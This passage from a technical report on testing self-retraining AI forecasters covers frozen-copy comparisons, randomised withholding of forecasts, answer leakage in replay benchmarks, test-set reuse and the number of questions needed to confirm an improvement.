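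The operator should also leave a gap between the last training outcome and the first test forecast. A test that begins the day after an update partly measures knowledge of last week's conditions. That knowledge helps users, so the immediate test is worth running too, but the operator needs to know how long the benefit lasts and can easily check by testing the saved copies on later questions. If the version from the end of June leads the original by 0.015 on July's questions, 0.010 on August's and 0.002 on September's, most of what it had learned was useful for only about two months.

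The comparison should report results on long-horizon questions separately. Sorting training questions by date keeps later events from leaking into earlier forecasts, but Paleka and colleagues object that it teaches the model to predict only over short horizons. A model that trains on Monday's outcomes and then forecasts Tuesday's always has the previous day's news in its weights and gets no practice forecasting six months ahead. An operator who cares about longer horizons should start asking questions that resolve in three, six and twelve months as soon as the forecaster goes live, because questions first asked after a problem appears could take up to a year to provide evidence.

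Some topics, such as shipping and public health, should stay out of training altogether. If the retrained version also beats the frozen copy on those topics, it has probably learned something general, such as how far to trust a single news report. If it does worse, training on other subjects may have harmed it. Results should also be reported by topic, because a single average can be dominated by one subject. Of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,353 concerned security and defence, and 3,220 of those came from one database of armed conflicts. An overall average would mostly measure how well a system extrapolates conflict statistics.

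The operator also needs a standing set of questions from earlier regimes, with the evidence available at the time. For interest rates, the set could include meetings from the long period without changes and from the run of increases. If the retrained version scores worse than the frozen copy on this set, it has either lost the ability to handle those conditions or now predicts as if recent conditions hold, regardless of the evidence. Either problem would matter if the old conditions returned. This is a replay test, so both versions need the same base model. A newer base model may have been trained on the answers.

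Holding out questions modestly reduces the number of outcomes the forecaster can learn from. Once a group of live questions has been fully scored, its outcomes can go into the training data, because the next comparison uses new questions. Only the reserved topics, the reserved events and the standing set have to stay out.

### Newer knowledge or better forecasting

A retrained version that passes these tests may still do better because it knows more. Paleka and colleagues point out that when a model trains on events in order, its weights contain information about earlier events when it forecasts later ones. It might beat its frozen copy because it weighs evidence better, or because it knows that a coalition collapsed in June. That fact is useful, but it goes out of date, and a paragraph of text could supply it to the frozen copy without training.

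A two-by-two test can separate the two explanations. The operator runs the frozen copy and the retrained version, each with and without a briefing on recent events. The briefing lists what has happened since the frozen copy's training ended, including the outcomes that the retrained version was trained on. It contains no probabilities or advice, and nothing from after the forecast date. All four combinations receive the same saved articles about each question, because otherwise the frozen copy could find the recent news through its own searches.

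These hypothetical Brier scores illustrate four possible results:

| Old weights | Old weights with briefing | New weights | New weights with briefing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.190 | Newer knowledge only |
| 0.210 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.180 | Better forecasting |
| 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.185 | 0.180 | Some of each |
| 0.210 | 0.185 | 0.195 | 0.195 | Newer knowledge, worse forecasting |

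Without a briefing, the new weights score better than the frozen copy in every row, so an operator who made only this ordinary comparison would approve all four updates. With the briefing, the results differ. In the first row, the frozen copy matches the new weights. In the second, the new weights keep their full lead of 0.020, and in the third their lead shrinks from 0.025 to 0.010. In the last row, the operator would get the best forecasts by keeping the old weights and adding the briefing.

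A briefing can also make the retrained model's forecasts worse. The model already learned about the coalition in training, so if it treats the briefing's mention of it as new evidence, it counts the same fact twice and becomes overconfident.

The test is better at ruling out skill than at proving it. A few pages of text can't include everything that can be learned from thousands of training questions, so a lead that remains after the briefing may still come from knowledge the briefing left out. How often each type of question resolves yes is especially easy to overlook. For example, a model may have learned that most questions about whether the temperature will fall within a given two-degree band resolve no. That is a fact about the questions, and the briefing could supply it by stating that 12% of them resolved yes last month.

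One extra control is the frozen copy with a freshly fitted Platt correction. If it matches the retrained version, training the weights was unnecessary. Another is a briefing of the same length about older events covered in both versions' training data, because a long text can change a model's answers whatever it contains. The reserved topics also help, since information about a coalition in June is unlikely to improve a forecast about shipping the following year.

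### Where the frozen copy misleads

A comparison with the frozen copy can't correct a bias in the answers. In the earlier example, missing answers made a true rate of 30% look like 41%. A version retrained on those answers forecasts 41%, while its frozen copy still forecasts 30%. The retrained version gets the better (lower) score on the retrieved answers, 0.241 against 0.253, but it would get the worse score on all the questions, 0.222 against 0.210.

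A similar problem arises when forecasts influence outcomes, even if every answer is correct. The bank's forecasts had settled at 40% and raised the default rate from 20% to 40%. Its frozen copy, saved before retraining, still forecasts 20%, but nobody acts on that forecast.

| What the bank acts on | Default rate | Retrained version at 40% | Frozen copy at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retrained version's forecast | 40% | 0.24 | 0.28 |
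| The frozen copy's forecast | 30% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| No forecast | 20% | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The standard comparison uses only the first row, where the retrained version scores 0.04 better than the frozen copy. The frozen copy scores 0.04 better among borrowers for whom the bank uses no forecast, and the two versions score the same if the bank acts on the frozen copy's forecast.

A bank that wants to know how much money it will lose under its current policy should use the retrained forecast, because it correctly predicts the defaults under that policy. A bank that wants to know which borrowers are risky before it raises their interest rates needs the last row. The most important result, which the Brier scores don't show, is that twice as many borrowers default when the bank acts on the retrained forecast as when it acts on no forecast.

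The first row alone doesn't show whether the forecasts caused the defaults. If a recession had raised the default rate to 40%, the two scores would again be 0.24 and 0.28, and the retrained version's better score would come entirely from adapting to the recession. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the data as a mixture of a part that responds to the deployed model and a part that changes for outside reasons, in proportions that can shift over time. Either part can produce the same record of forecasts and outcomes, so the operator has to create a difference that only the forecasts can explain.

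### Randomising who sees which forecast

The direct way to do this is to assign cases at random to three groups. People act on the retrained version's forecast in the first group, act on the frozen copy's in the second, and see no forecast in the third. Both versions forecast every case, even when their forecasts aren't shown. A recession affects all three groups equally, so if their default rates differ by more than chance would explain, the forecasts must be the cause. Unlike Hardt's estimate from successive rounds of retraining, this comparison also works when conditions are changing.

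Randomisation is essential because forecasts depend on the evidence. Borrowers with a high forecast risk of default would default more often than others even if the bank ignored the forecasts, so comparing the two groups doesn't show whether the forecasts influence defaults. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that can run before a model exists. It assigns each case a yes or no prediction by coin flip, records the outcomes, and uses a standard statistical test to check whether they differ between the two groups.

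Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula for the minimum group size gives about 40 cases per group if the rates are 20% and 40%. With groups that small, the test would detect the difference only about half the time. For rates of 20% and 21%, the formula gives about 12,500 per group, which few operators could collect. They call such cases regions of indistinguishability. Their test also assumes that the forecast influences every case equally. If a forecast raised the rate by 10 points for half the cases and lowered it by 10 points for the rest, the averages would match and the test would detect no influence.

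Acting on a coin flip is hard to justify when a wrong prediction could hurt someone. Assigning people to one of two real versions is gentler and limits the damage if the new version is worse. But if the versions usually differ by only a few points, their effects will be hard to tell apart. The group without a forecast provides a larger contrast.

How large should that group be? Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, study this for medical risk scores. They withhold the score from n randomly chosen patients out of N and train the next score only on those patients, whose outcomes it could not have influenced. They choose n to minimise the total cost,

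k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

The average harm to a patient without a score, such as the risk of falling ill, is k₁. For a patient with a score it is k₂(n), which falls as n grows because more training data make the score more accurate. A larger group therefore helps everyone else but leaves more patients without a score. If the score's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, the best group size grows in proportion to the square root of N, so a population four times as large needs a group twice as large.

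Their main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new score every five years, they estimate the best group size at 10,271 of the 400,000 women, or about 2.6% (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438). A second method gave 13,313 women, with almost the same expected number of cases, so the exact size isn't critical. They recommend erring on the large side, because a score trained on too few patients can harm everyone who receives it. These figures rest partly on synthetic data because the original patient records weren't available.

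Withholding risk scores is an ethical problem because it harms some of the women who go without them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give two estimates of the illness rate without a score, 2.2% and 2.35%. Combined with their expected total of 8,172 cases, these imply roughly 17 to 32 additional cases of pre-eclampsia among the women in the withheld group. The researchers argue that the alternatives also cause harm, but spread it over the whole population. Under their assumptions, including gradual changes in risk, the avoidable harm from never updating, or from retraining on treated patients, grows at least in proportion to the population. With a withheld group and suitably frequent updates, a population eight times as large can suffer only about four times the harm.

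They accept that this argument fails where leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable. The argument is easiest to make for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary care is often good enough and a missed case isn't life-threatening.

Hospitals can't use patients who received a score but no treatment in place of a group without scores, because the score helped doctors decide whom to leave untreated. Doctors may also learn how the score works and apply the same reasoning to patients without one. Assigning whole groups of doctors to work with or without the score reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

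An operator who wants to both train and test on the withheld group has to split it, because a version can't be tested fairly on patients it was trained on. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues chose their group size for training, so a reliable test may need more people.

Forecasts of public events are easy to withhold, but it is often impossible to randomise the withholding well. A forecaster can keep a random half of its company earnings forecasts private, but it can't do the same with a presidential election, because there is only one and half the voters can't be shielded from a famous forecast about it. Publishing a random half of the forecasts a week late might work for events that people respond to quickly. Withholding or delaying a flood warning is not defensible.

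### Matching failures to comparisons

No single comparison detects every way that retraining can go wrong. The comparisons in the last column are often the easiest to run, so an operator probably has those results already.

| Failure | Comparison that reveals it | Comparison that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of outcomes | Both versions on a random sample of questions, scored after every deadline, with missing answers looked up by hand | Both versions on only the questions that the software chose and managed to resolve |
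| Influence on outcomes | Event rates and scores in random groups that see the new forecast, the old forecast or none | The retrained version against a silent frozen copy, when everyone acts on the retrained forecast |
| Overfitting to recent conditions | The same saved versions on new events several months after the update | Both versions in the week after the update |
| Forgetting | Both versions on the standing set from earlier regimes and on topics absent from recent training | Both versions on new questions about the topics in recent training |
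| Easier questions | Both versions on the same new questions | The retrained version's average score this month against its average last month |

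## Replayed questions and reused test sets

Comparing a retrained forecaster with its frozen copy on live questions is slow. A developer who changes the forecaster's instructions today may have to wait three months for the questions to resolve, and another three to test the next change. Many developers therefore also run replay tests, in which the forecaster answers questions that have already resolved but sees only material from before a chosen past date. FutureSearch, in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), says replays made most of the work behind its forecasting bot possible, because developers can use them to grade a change within hours.

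### Three replay benchmarks

FutureSearch runs its replays on Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3). For each question, its software saved tens of thousands of web pages before the answer was known. The forecaster starts at a simulated date, searches the saved pages and gives a probability, which the software can score immediately. The search tool returns nothing from after that date. Running the whole set once costs about $2,000.

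Because the questions and pages stay the same, a developer can test one change at a time. For example, FutureSearch found that switching GPT-5.5 to its maker's agent software improved its forecasts, while the same switch made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.8 at the same effort setting.

In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a replay environment for training as well as testing. The training events opened and closed between June 2025 and February 2026, and the test events between March and May 2026. They dropped any event that crossed a boundary. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on a larger model's worked forecasts, which improved its multi-option Brier score on the test events from 0.924 to 0.749. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771, so most of the improvement only brought the model up to that baseline.

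*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes FABench, whose software can build a question set for any past date its news archive covers. FutureSearch has to save its pages while the questions are still open, so it must plan each set in advance.

| | BTF-3 | Forecast-Dojo | FABench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved questions | 1,907, later 2,386 | 1,568 events from Polymarket | 287 |
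| Evidence | Tens of thousands of saved web pages per question | 18.8 million dated news articles | 20.1 million archived news pages, Wikipedia and screened web search |
| Forecast date | Set for each question | Several per event | 1 July 2026 for all questions |

### Do replay results match live ones?

The published evidence is encouraging but thin. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025), who built the first edition of *Bench to the Future* for FutureSearch, report that replays can produce results comparable to live forecasts on questions that were still open. FutureSearch also says that replay rankings track live rankings. Its bot placed first of 163 bots in a Metaculus tournament in summer 2026, and later stood second of 284.

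All of this evidence comes from the company that runs the benchmark and sells the forecaster. The tournament results show that a team can build a strong bot mostly on replays, but they don't show that replays can identify the better of two successive versions, which is harder than ranking different models. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports Brier scores from 0.131 to 0.165 for four models on BTF-2, the previous edition of the benchmark. A leak that changed a score by 0.01 would be unlikely to reverse the order of the best and worst models, but it could easily hide the effect of one round of retraining or create the appearance of one.

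### How the answers leak

A forecaster can sometimes infer the answer to a question from its inclusion in the test set. Paleka and colleagues imagine a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, replayed in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. A forecaster that knows it is in a replay can work this out without knowing anything about her health.

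The early-resolution bias also affects test sets. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of Halawi and colleagues' questions had resolved early, and that at least 10% of a 2025 set by Tao and colleagues were trivial for a similar reason. If a forecaster gets those questions exactly right instead of averaging a score of 0.20 on them, its overall score improves by about 0.008 on the first set and 0.020 on the second. A frozen copy may exploit the same bias, so part of the effect cancels when the two are compared. But a forecaster that trains on replayed questions can learn to exploit it, which looks like better forecasting. As with training data, the remedy is to leave out questions whose deadlines have not yet passed.

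Questions written from later news have similar shortcuts. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions that Dai and colleagues generated from news articles. Forecast-Dojo has a milder version of the problem. Ye, Wang and colleagues removed events whose market price stayed nearly flat without a clear direction, but nobody could have known at the start which events those would be. Prices for the remaining events moved more than usual, so a forecaster tuned on them may expect too much change.

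Search can also leak later information, because a website can update a page without changing its publication date or show today's headlines beside an old article. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January–September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

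Screening web pages helps but misses some leaks. In FABench, a language model checks each live web page and withholds it if it contains later information or if its timing is unclear. This removed 16.0% of 302,561 pages. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that about 1.5% of the search results that passed its four-layer defence leaked. If those leaks are spread at random, a forecaster that sees 20 results has a 26% chance of seeing at least one leak, although many leaks won't reveal the answer.

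The screening model should not have access to the answer either. Wang and colleagues criticise another replay system, Agentic Time Machine, for using a filter that does. The filter withheld a genuine forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because it matched the outcome.

Search results can leak later information even when every page is dated correctly, because the search engine ranks old pages using more recent data. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and got pages about American politics near the top, although the date had no such association until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. When they limited a search for "wuhan" to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute.

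Freezing the pages does not fix this. FutureSearch's search tool, RetroSearch, runs a live search and then removes pages that aren't in its saved collection. Wang and colleagues object that later events can still raise a page's ranking. FABench ranks its archive using only word statistics from before the forecast date, but its web results also start from a live search engine. All eight models that Wang and colleagues tested scored slightly better with screened web search than with the archive alone. For GPT-6 Astra, the difference was about 0.006 in Brier score. That difference could come from better coverage or from leaks, and it is about as large as the gain an operator might hope for from an update.

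A model's training data may also extend past its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it answered that there was no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. That answer may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing the visit in October. Liptay and colleagues reported a clearer case, in which Claude Opus 4.7, with a cutoff of January 2026, appeared to use later information on BTF-2, whose questions date from October 2025.

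### Measuring the leak

Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a tester can't detect leaked answers by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, with gaps of up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd. A model legitimately knows more about events close to its cutoff, and this produces the same pattern of scores as a leak. Zhang and Stadie prove that a tester can't tell the two apart from scores and outcomes alone, even by adding more questions.

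They also work out how much a partly remembered answer is worth. Let h be the honest forecast, y the outcome and w the share of the distance to the outcome that memory covers. The model then states

(1 − w)h + wy.

If a model gives weight w to the remembered outcome and 1 − w to the forecast it would make without memory, its error is multiplied by 1 − w and its squared error by (1 − w)². For example, if the forecast without memory is 40% for an event that happened and w is 0.5, the model states 70%, and its squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09, which is 75% of the improvement that full recall would give. Even a w of 0.03 would improve an average score from 0.20 to 0.188.

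Most checks would miss a leak this small. Wang and colleagues argue that none of their models appears to know the answers, because the best one scored 55 without search, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. But a model with no forecasting skill that started at 50% on every question would also score 55 if w were 0.1. Ordinary skill is the likelier explanation, but the score can't rule out a small leak.

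FutureSearch ran further checks before publishing results for Claude Opus 5, whose May 2026 cutoff is close to the questions' dates. The model named none of five results from May events, such as the winner of the Kentucky Derby. It didn't make unusually many near-certain forecasts, and the important sources behind its biggest wins were all old enough. FutureSearch found no leaked answers, and these checks make a large leak unlikely. But a w of less than 0.06 could produce the gap between Opus 5's score of 0.116 on the yes-or-no questions and Opus 4.8's score of 0.130.

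Zhang and Stadie need something from outside the replay to measure a leak. One option is a reliable cutoff date. Forecasting skill should fade gradually around that date, while memorised answers stop suddenly, so a jump in the score indicates a leak. Another option is a clean model whose knowledge fades in the same way as the suspect model's. Suppose the suspect model's Brier score is 0.15 on questions before its cutoff and 0.19 on later ones, while the clean model's goes from 0.17 to 0.18. The suspect model worsened by 0.04 and the clean one by 0.01, so the estimated leak is 0.03, and the suspect model's adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.18.

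These methods were tested with a planted leak. Two copies of one model were trained on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that news-style articles about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. One article per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. There was no effect on questions without planted articles. The leak helped most where the model was weakest. With 64 articles, the gain was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest.

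None of the five commercial models in this test had a significant leak after adjustment against a matched model, but the method could not reliably detect leaks smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff when compared with archived live forecasts from related models, but only 60 questions came before the cutoff. Such a jump is also a poor estimate of the average leak. In the planted test, the jump was 0.052 while the true average leak was 0.024, partly because the articles also made the model worse on later questions.

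An operator who retrains could reproduce the planted test by training a second version on the same material with the outcomes removed. That version would be a better control than the frozen copy because it would share the new version's legitimate knowledge of recent events. But an adjustment that misses leaks below 0.05 can't make a test reliable enough to detect an improvement of 0.01.

### A dating rule for successive versions

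A replay set that is clean for a model that never changes stays clean, but a self-retraining forecaster takes in newer outcomes at every update, so a set that was clean for one version contains known answers for the next. Suppose an operator builds a set of questions with a forecast date of 1 March and deadlines up to 31 May. The set is clean for a version saved in February. In June the operator retrains the forecaster on the spring's outcomes. The new version can now use answers from its training data, while the frozen February version still has to forecast them. If each later update adds more reports of the same events, the retrained versions' lead over the frozen one may keep growing, and a chart of their scores will look like the compounding gains the operator hoped for.

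Removing the test questions from the training data doesn't keep the answers out, because they can still get in through related questions, news articles, a new base model or stored lessons. For example, once Ability AI's agents have stored the lesson that OPEC+ changed its output faster than expected, replaying that month's oil questions no longer tests forecasting.

A set stays valid if its dates are in this order:

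latest information in any version < forecast date < last deadline ≤ day of the test.

"Latest information" means the newest outcome, article or lesson that any compared version has used, including outcomes used to fit a probability correction. The safe date for the base model is its release date, since Paleka and colleagues note that the real cutoff may be a few months later than the stated one. By this standard, FABench's first set is too early for most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, because those models came out after 1 July 2026.

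The rule leaves few resolved questions for testing a forecaster that updates often. If it retrains at the end of every month and its questions take two months to resolve, the June version can't be tested on July's questions until September. By then the forecaster has updated in July and August, and July's questions are no longer valid for the latest version. That version can be tested only on questions opened since the August update. Most of those are still open, so the test has to wait for them to resolve, as a live test would.

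A replay can still test a retraining method. In September, the operator can train a candidate using only what was known on 30 June, starting from a base model released by then, and replay July's questions. If the new method beats the old one, the operator applies it to all the outcomes up to September. The resulting version still needs a live test, because the replay tested a version trained on less data.

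### The best of 20 equal updates

Even a clean test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidate updates, all exactly as good as the current version, on the same 400 questions. If the difference in score between a candidate and the current version has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, each candidate's average difference has a standard error of 0.1/√400 = 0.005. About half the candidates will look better than the current version by chance. If the average differences are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the 20 will be on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the best-scoring candidate will seem to improve the score by about 0.009.

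A 95% confidence interval offers little protection. Each useless candidate has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Comparing the winner with the frozen copy doesn't help either, because the developer chose the winner for its score on those same questions, and that score was high by luck.

| Equal candidates tried | Winner's apparent gain on 400 questions | On 1,907 questions |
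|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.007 |

These figures assume that the candidates' errors are independent. If the gaps have a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible for small variations on one design, then on 400 questions the best of 20 leads by 0.007 instead of 0.009. But the luck can add up if each month's winner becomes the starting point for the next 20 candidates. If each month's luck is independent, three months of useless changes would appear to improve the score by about 0.028.

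Developers don't always notice when they are using test scores to choose between versions of a model. The Tinker recipe scored nine stages of each training run on the same 256 questions, so keeping the best stage would mean choosing among nine candidates. A test set can also become less reliable when several research groups reuse it. The reported numbers of training events, training forecasts and test events are identical for the ALPHABET trial and Forecast-Dojo's fine-tuning experiment, so both probably used the same 230 test events.

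Reuse has sometimes done less harm than this arithmetic implies. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark researchers had reused for years. Models scored lower on the new images, but their ranking barely changed. However, ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, and researchers were often looking for large improvements. A forecaster's developer may be looking for a gain of 0.005 with a few hundred questions.

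### Keeping a test honest

The simplest remedy is for the developer to choose among the 20 candidates on the old set and then test only the winner on 400 unseen questions. If the winner is no better than the current version, its expected lead on the new questions is zero, and its chance of looking significantly better falls from 40% to 2.5%. Those questions are no longer fresh after the test, but FABench's software can supply new sets for later dates. *ForecastGym* (2026) describes a benchmark that is both live and replayable.

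When fresh questions are scarce, the developer can hold back part of the test set, score only finalists on it, and decide in advance how many times to use it. The developer should also record every candidate, including abandoned ones, because a lead of 0.009 is more likely to be chance after 20 attempts than after one.

In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed a more elaborate method, the reusable holdout. The developer works on one set of questions while software keeps a second set hidden. When the developer submits a candidate, the software compares its scores on the two sets. Suppose the threshold for the gap between them is set at 0.015, and the candidate scores 0.170 on the open set and 0.172 on the hidden one. The gap is within the threshold, so the software returns 0.170, and the developer learns almost nothing about the hidden questions. If the hidden score is 0.190, the software returns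 that score with some random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times before the hidden set needs replacing. The software also adds random noise to the threshold. The noise stops the developer from gradually fitting the candidates to the hidden answers.

This allows many more tests than opening the hidden set each time, as long as few candidates overfit the open one. But the threshold has to be several standard errors wide to ignore differences due to chance. With 400 questions and a standard error of 0.005, it would be larger than most gains retraining is likely to produce, so the method can detect serious overfitting but can't confirm a small improvement.

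FutureSearch accepts that a team can overfit its own benchmark, so it treats outside tournaments, where the organisers choose the questions, as the final test. *AI forecasting in 2026* also questions replay-based claims that bots have matched the best human forecasters, and calls for live tournaments instead. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page is not an independent check, because it takes its results from FutureSearch.

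Developers can also report only their best results from an outside scoreboard. On ForecastBench, FutureSearch reports the rank of its best-placed bot, 19th of 506 entries. For Metaculus's two-week MiniBench tournaments, FutureSearch (2026) lists 11 scored results between June and October, ranging from first place to 17th, with three wins. Quoting only the wins would give a much better impression than the full list does. To test retraining on such a scoreboard, the operator would have to enter the retrained version and the frozen copy under separate names and commit in advance to reporting both.

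## How many questions are needed, and when to accept an update

After the retrained version and its frozen copy answer the same new questions, the operator has to decide whether the gap between their scores is real or due to chance. Suppose the retrained version averages 0.180 and the frozen copy 0.185 on 400 questions. At the noise level estimated below, two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about one time in eight.

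### The standard error of a paired difference

Over n questions, the standard error of the paired difference is

s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation, across questions, of the gap between the two versions' scores. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

Pairing can greatly reduce the number of questions needed because hard questions worsen both scores. When FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 through two different agent programs, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.91. If both sets have variance σ² and correlation r, their difference has a variance of 2σ²(1 − r), compared with 2σ² without pairing. At a correlation of 0.91, testing the two versions on separate questions would take about 11 times as many questions per version.

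FutureSearch also published a result from which s can be estimated. Its production forecaster led the best single-model agent in its table by 0.010 on 1,810 questions, with a confidence interval of about ±0.003. This implies

s ≈ 0.003 × √1,810 / 1.96 ≈ 0.065.

Because the interval is rounded, s could be from 0.054 to 0.076. The scores also combine yes-or-no questions with numeric ones, so s may differ for yes-or-no questions alone.

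### From noise to numbers

A test at the 5% level calls a difference real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, known as 80% power, the true difference δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The required number of questions is therefore

n = (2.8 × s/δ)².

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. When s is 0.065, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 330 questions, 0.005 takes about 1,300, and 0.002 takes about 8,300.

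These figures assume independent questions and two systems as similar as the ones FutureSearch compared. If s were 0.1, the first figure would be about 780. A retrained version may resemble its frozen copy more closely than that, which would reduce the number of questions needed, but language models also give different answers each time they run. If forecasts of an event with a 30% chance vary by 5 percentage points between runs, two runs of the same version produce score differences with a standard deviation of 0.065. Averaging four runs per question would halve this part of the noise but take four times as much computing, which may be worthwhile when live questions are scarce.

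Rare, large misses also complicate the comparison. In FutureSearch's test of the two agent programs at maximum reasoning effort, the model maker's own program scored better on 51% of the questions but worse on average, because its bad misses were larger. Counting wins would have led to choosing the wrong program. A small test can also fail to include any of these misses. If an update worsens the score by 0.8 on one question in 200, the average score worsens by 0.004, but a test of 100 questions has a 61% chance of containing no such miss.

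### Questions that share an event

Related questions provide less evidence than independent ones. If each event settles k questions, and the paired differences within an event have a correlation of ρ, the required number of questions grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ.

With ten questions per event and a correlation ρ of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. However many questions the operator asks about an event, they can't provide more information than 1/ρ independent questions, which is five here.

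The correlation can be much higher. In the earlier example of 40 policy questions that depended on one election, the differences between the calibrated and overconfident forecasters have a correlation of 0.64. The factor is then about 26, so the 40 questions are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones.

An operator can allow for shared events by resampling whole events instead of single questions when calculating the confidence interval. FutureSearch resamples questions, so its interval is too narrow if many questions share events. Even with a factor of 2.8, the interval would widen only to ±0.005, so the lead of 0.010 would still be clear.

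### How long it takes

FutureSearch says a season of a live forecasting tournament has a few hundred questions, which would be 100 a month if a season has 300 questions and lasts three months. An operator who writes questions might produce 20 a day, and FutureWorld resolves about 320 a day. The times below assume ten questions per event and a correlation of 0.2.

| Difference in Brier score | Questions if independent | Questions with shared events | Time at 100 a month | Time at 20 a day | Time at 320 a day |
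|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 330 | 930 | 9 months | 7 weeks | 3 days |
| 0.005 | 1,300 | 3,700 | 3 years | 6 months | 12 days |
| 0.002 | 8,300 | 23,200 | 19 years | 3 years | 10 weeks |

The operator also has to wait for the last questions to resolve. The final column is too optimistic because three days of questions cover only three days of news, so one unusual day could decide the result.

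A first round of training is easy to test. Several of the historical trials improved the Brier score by about 0.03, which would take about 200 independent questions to detect even if s were as high as 0.15. Later rounds are much harder to test: the last round of skill-writing in EvoForesight improved the score by 0.001, and confirming a gain of that size would take about 33,000 independent questions.

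If a forecaster retrains every month and gets 20 outcomes a day, its operator can therefore detect only monthly gains of about 0.012 or more. Testing several updates together makes more sense. If six updates each improve the score by 0.002, the sixth version leads the original by 0.012, and about 650 questions are enough to detect this even when questions share events. The operator won't know which updates helped but will know whether retraining is working.

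### Looking before the test is over

Few operators will wait months without checking the results, but an ordinary p-value is only valid for a single planned check. Suppose two versions are equally good, 100 questions resolve each month, and the operator stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. The chance of a false alarm is 5% at the first check but about 19% over ten monthly checks. If the operator checks after every one of the 1,000 questions, the chance is above 50%.

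Stopping early also exaggerates real gains. After 100 questions, a lead must be at least 0.013 to be significant, so an update with a true gain of 0.005 can pass at that point only if its measured gain is more than twice the true one.

The classic tests for comparing forecasts rely on assumptions that limit their use in deciding when to accept an update. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) summarises these assumptions. Diebold and Mariano's 1995 test uses the average difference in scores and assumes that the statistical pattern of the data stays the same over time, which is false if a lead fades in the months after an update. Giacomini and White's 2006 test compares forecasters' accuracy given what was known when the forecasts were made. It allows conditions to change, but it requires forecasters to learn from a window of fixed length and assumes that events far apart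 in time are nearly unrelated. Both tests also require the operator to fix the number of questions in advance.

Choe and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after every outcome. With 95% probability, every interval contains the true average difference up to that point, so the operator can check as often as they like and stop at any time. The method requires a score with fixed limits, such as the Brier score, but makes almost no assumptions about how events unfold.

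They also measure the evidence with an e-process, which works like the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the retrained version is better. If it isn't better, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching $20 is therefore evidence at the 5% level, whenever it happens. To test in both directions, the operator adds a second gambler who bets that the retrained version is worse, and raises the threshold for each to $40.

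Henzi and Ziegel's earlier method (2022) also allows continuous checking, but it tests whether one forecaster is at least as good as another at every point in time. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that the second forecaster was better at some point. A retrained version could therefore pass because it did better in its first week, when its knowledge was fresh, even if it has been worse ever since. Choe and Ramdas test average performance, which is closer to what an operator wants to know.

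Checking continuously requires wider intervals. One common type of confidence sequence extends about 3.0 standard errors on either side, instead of 1.96, at the sample size it is tuned for. Reaching 80% power at that point takes almost twice as many questions, although a large difference will usually show up well before then. Small differences still take a long time to detect. Choe and Ramdas compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, and the sequence clearly favoured the betting odds only after about 10,000 games, or roughly four seasons.

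A confidence sequence doesn't correct the bias from questions that resolve early, so the operator should add each group of questions only after its last deadline. The operator should also combine related questions into one observation per event. If some forecasts stay open while others resolve, the operator should use Choe and Ramdas's version of the confidence sequence for forecasts made several steps ahead.

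### Accept, hold or reverse

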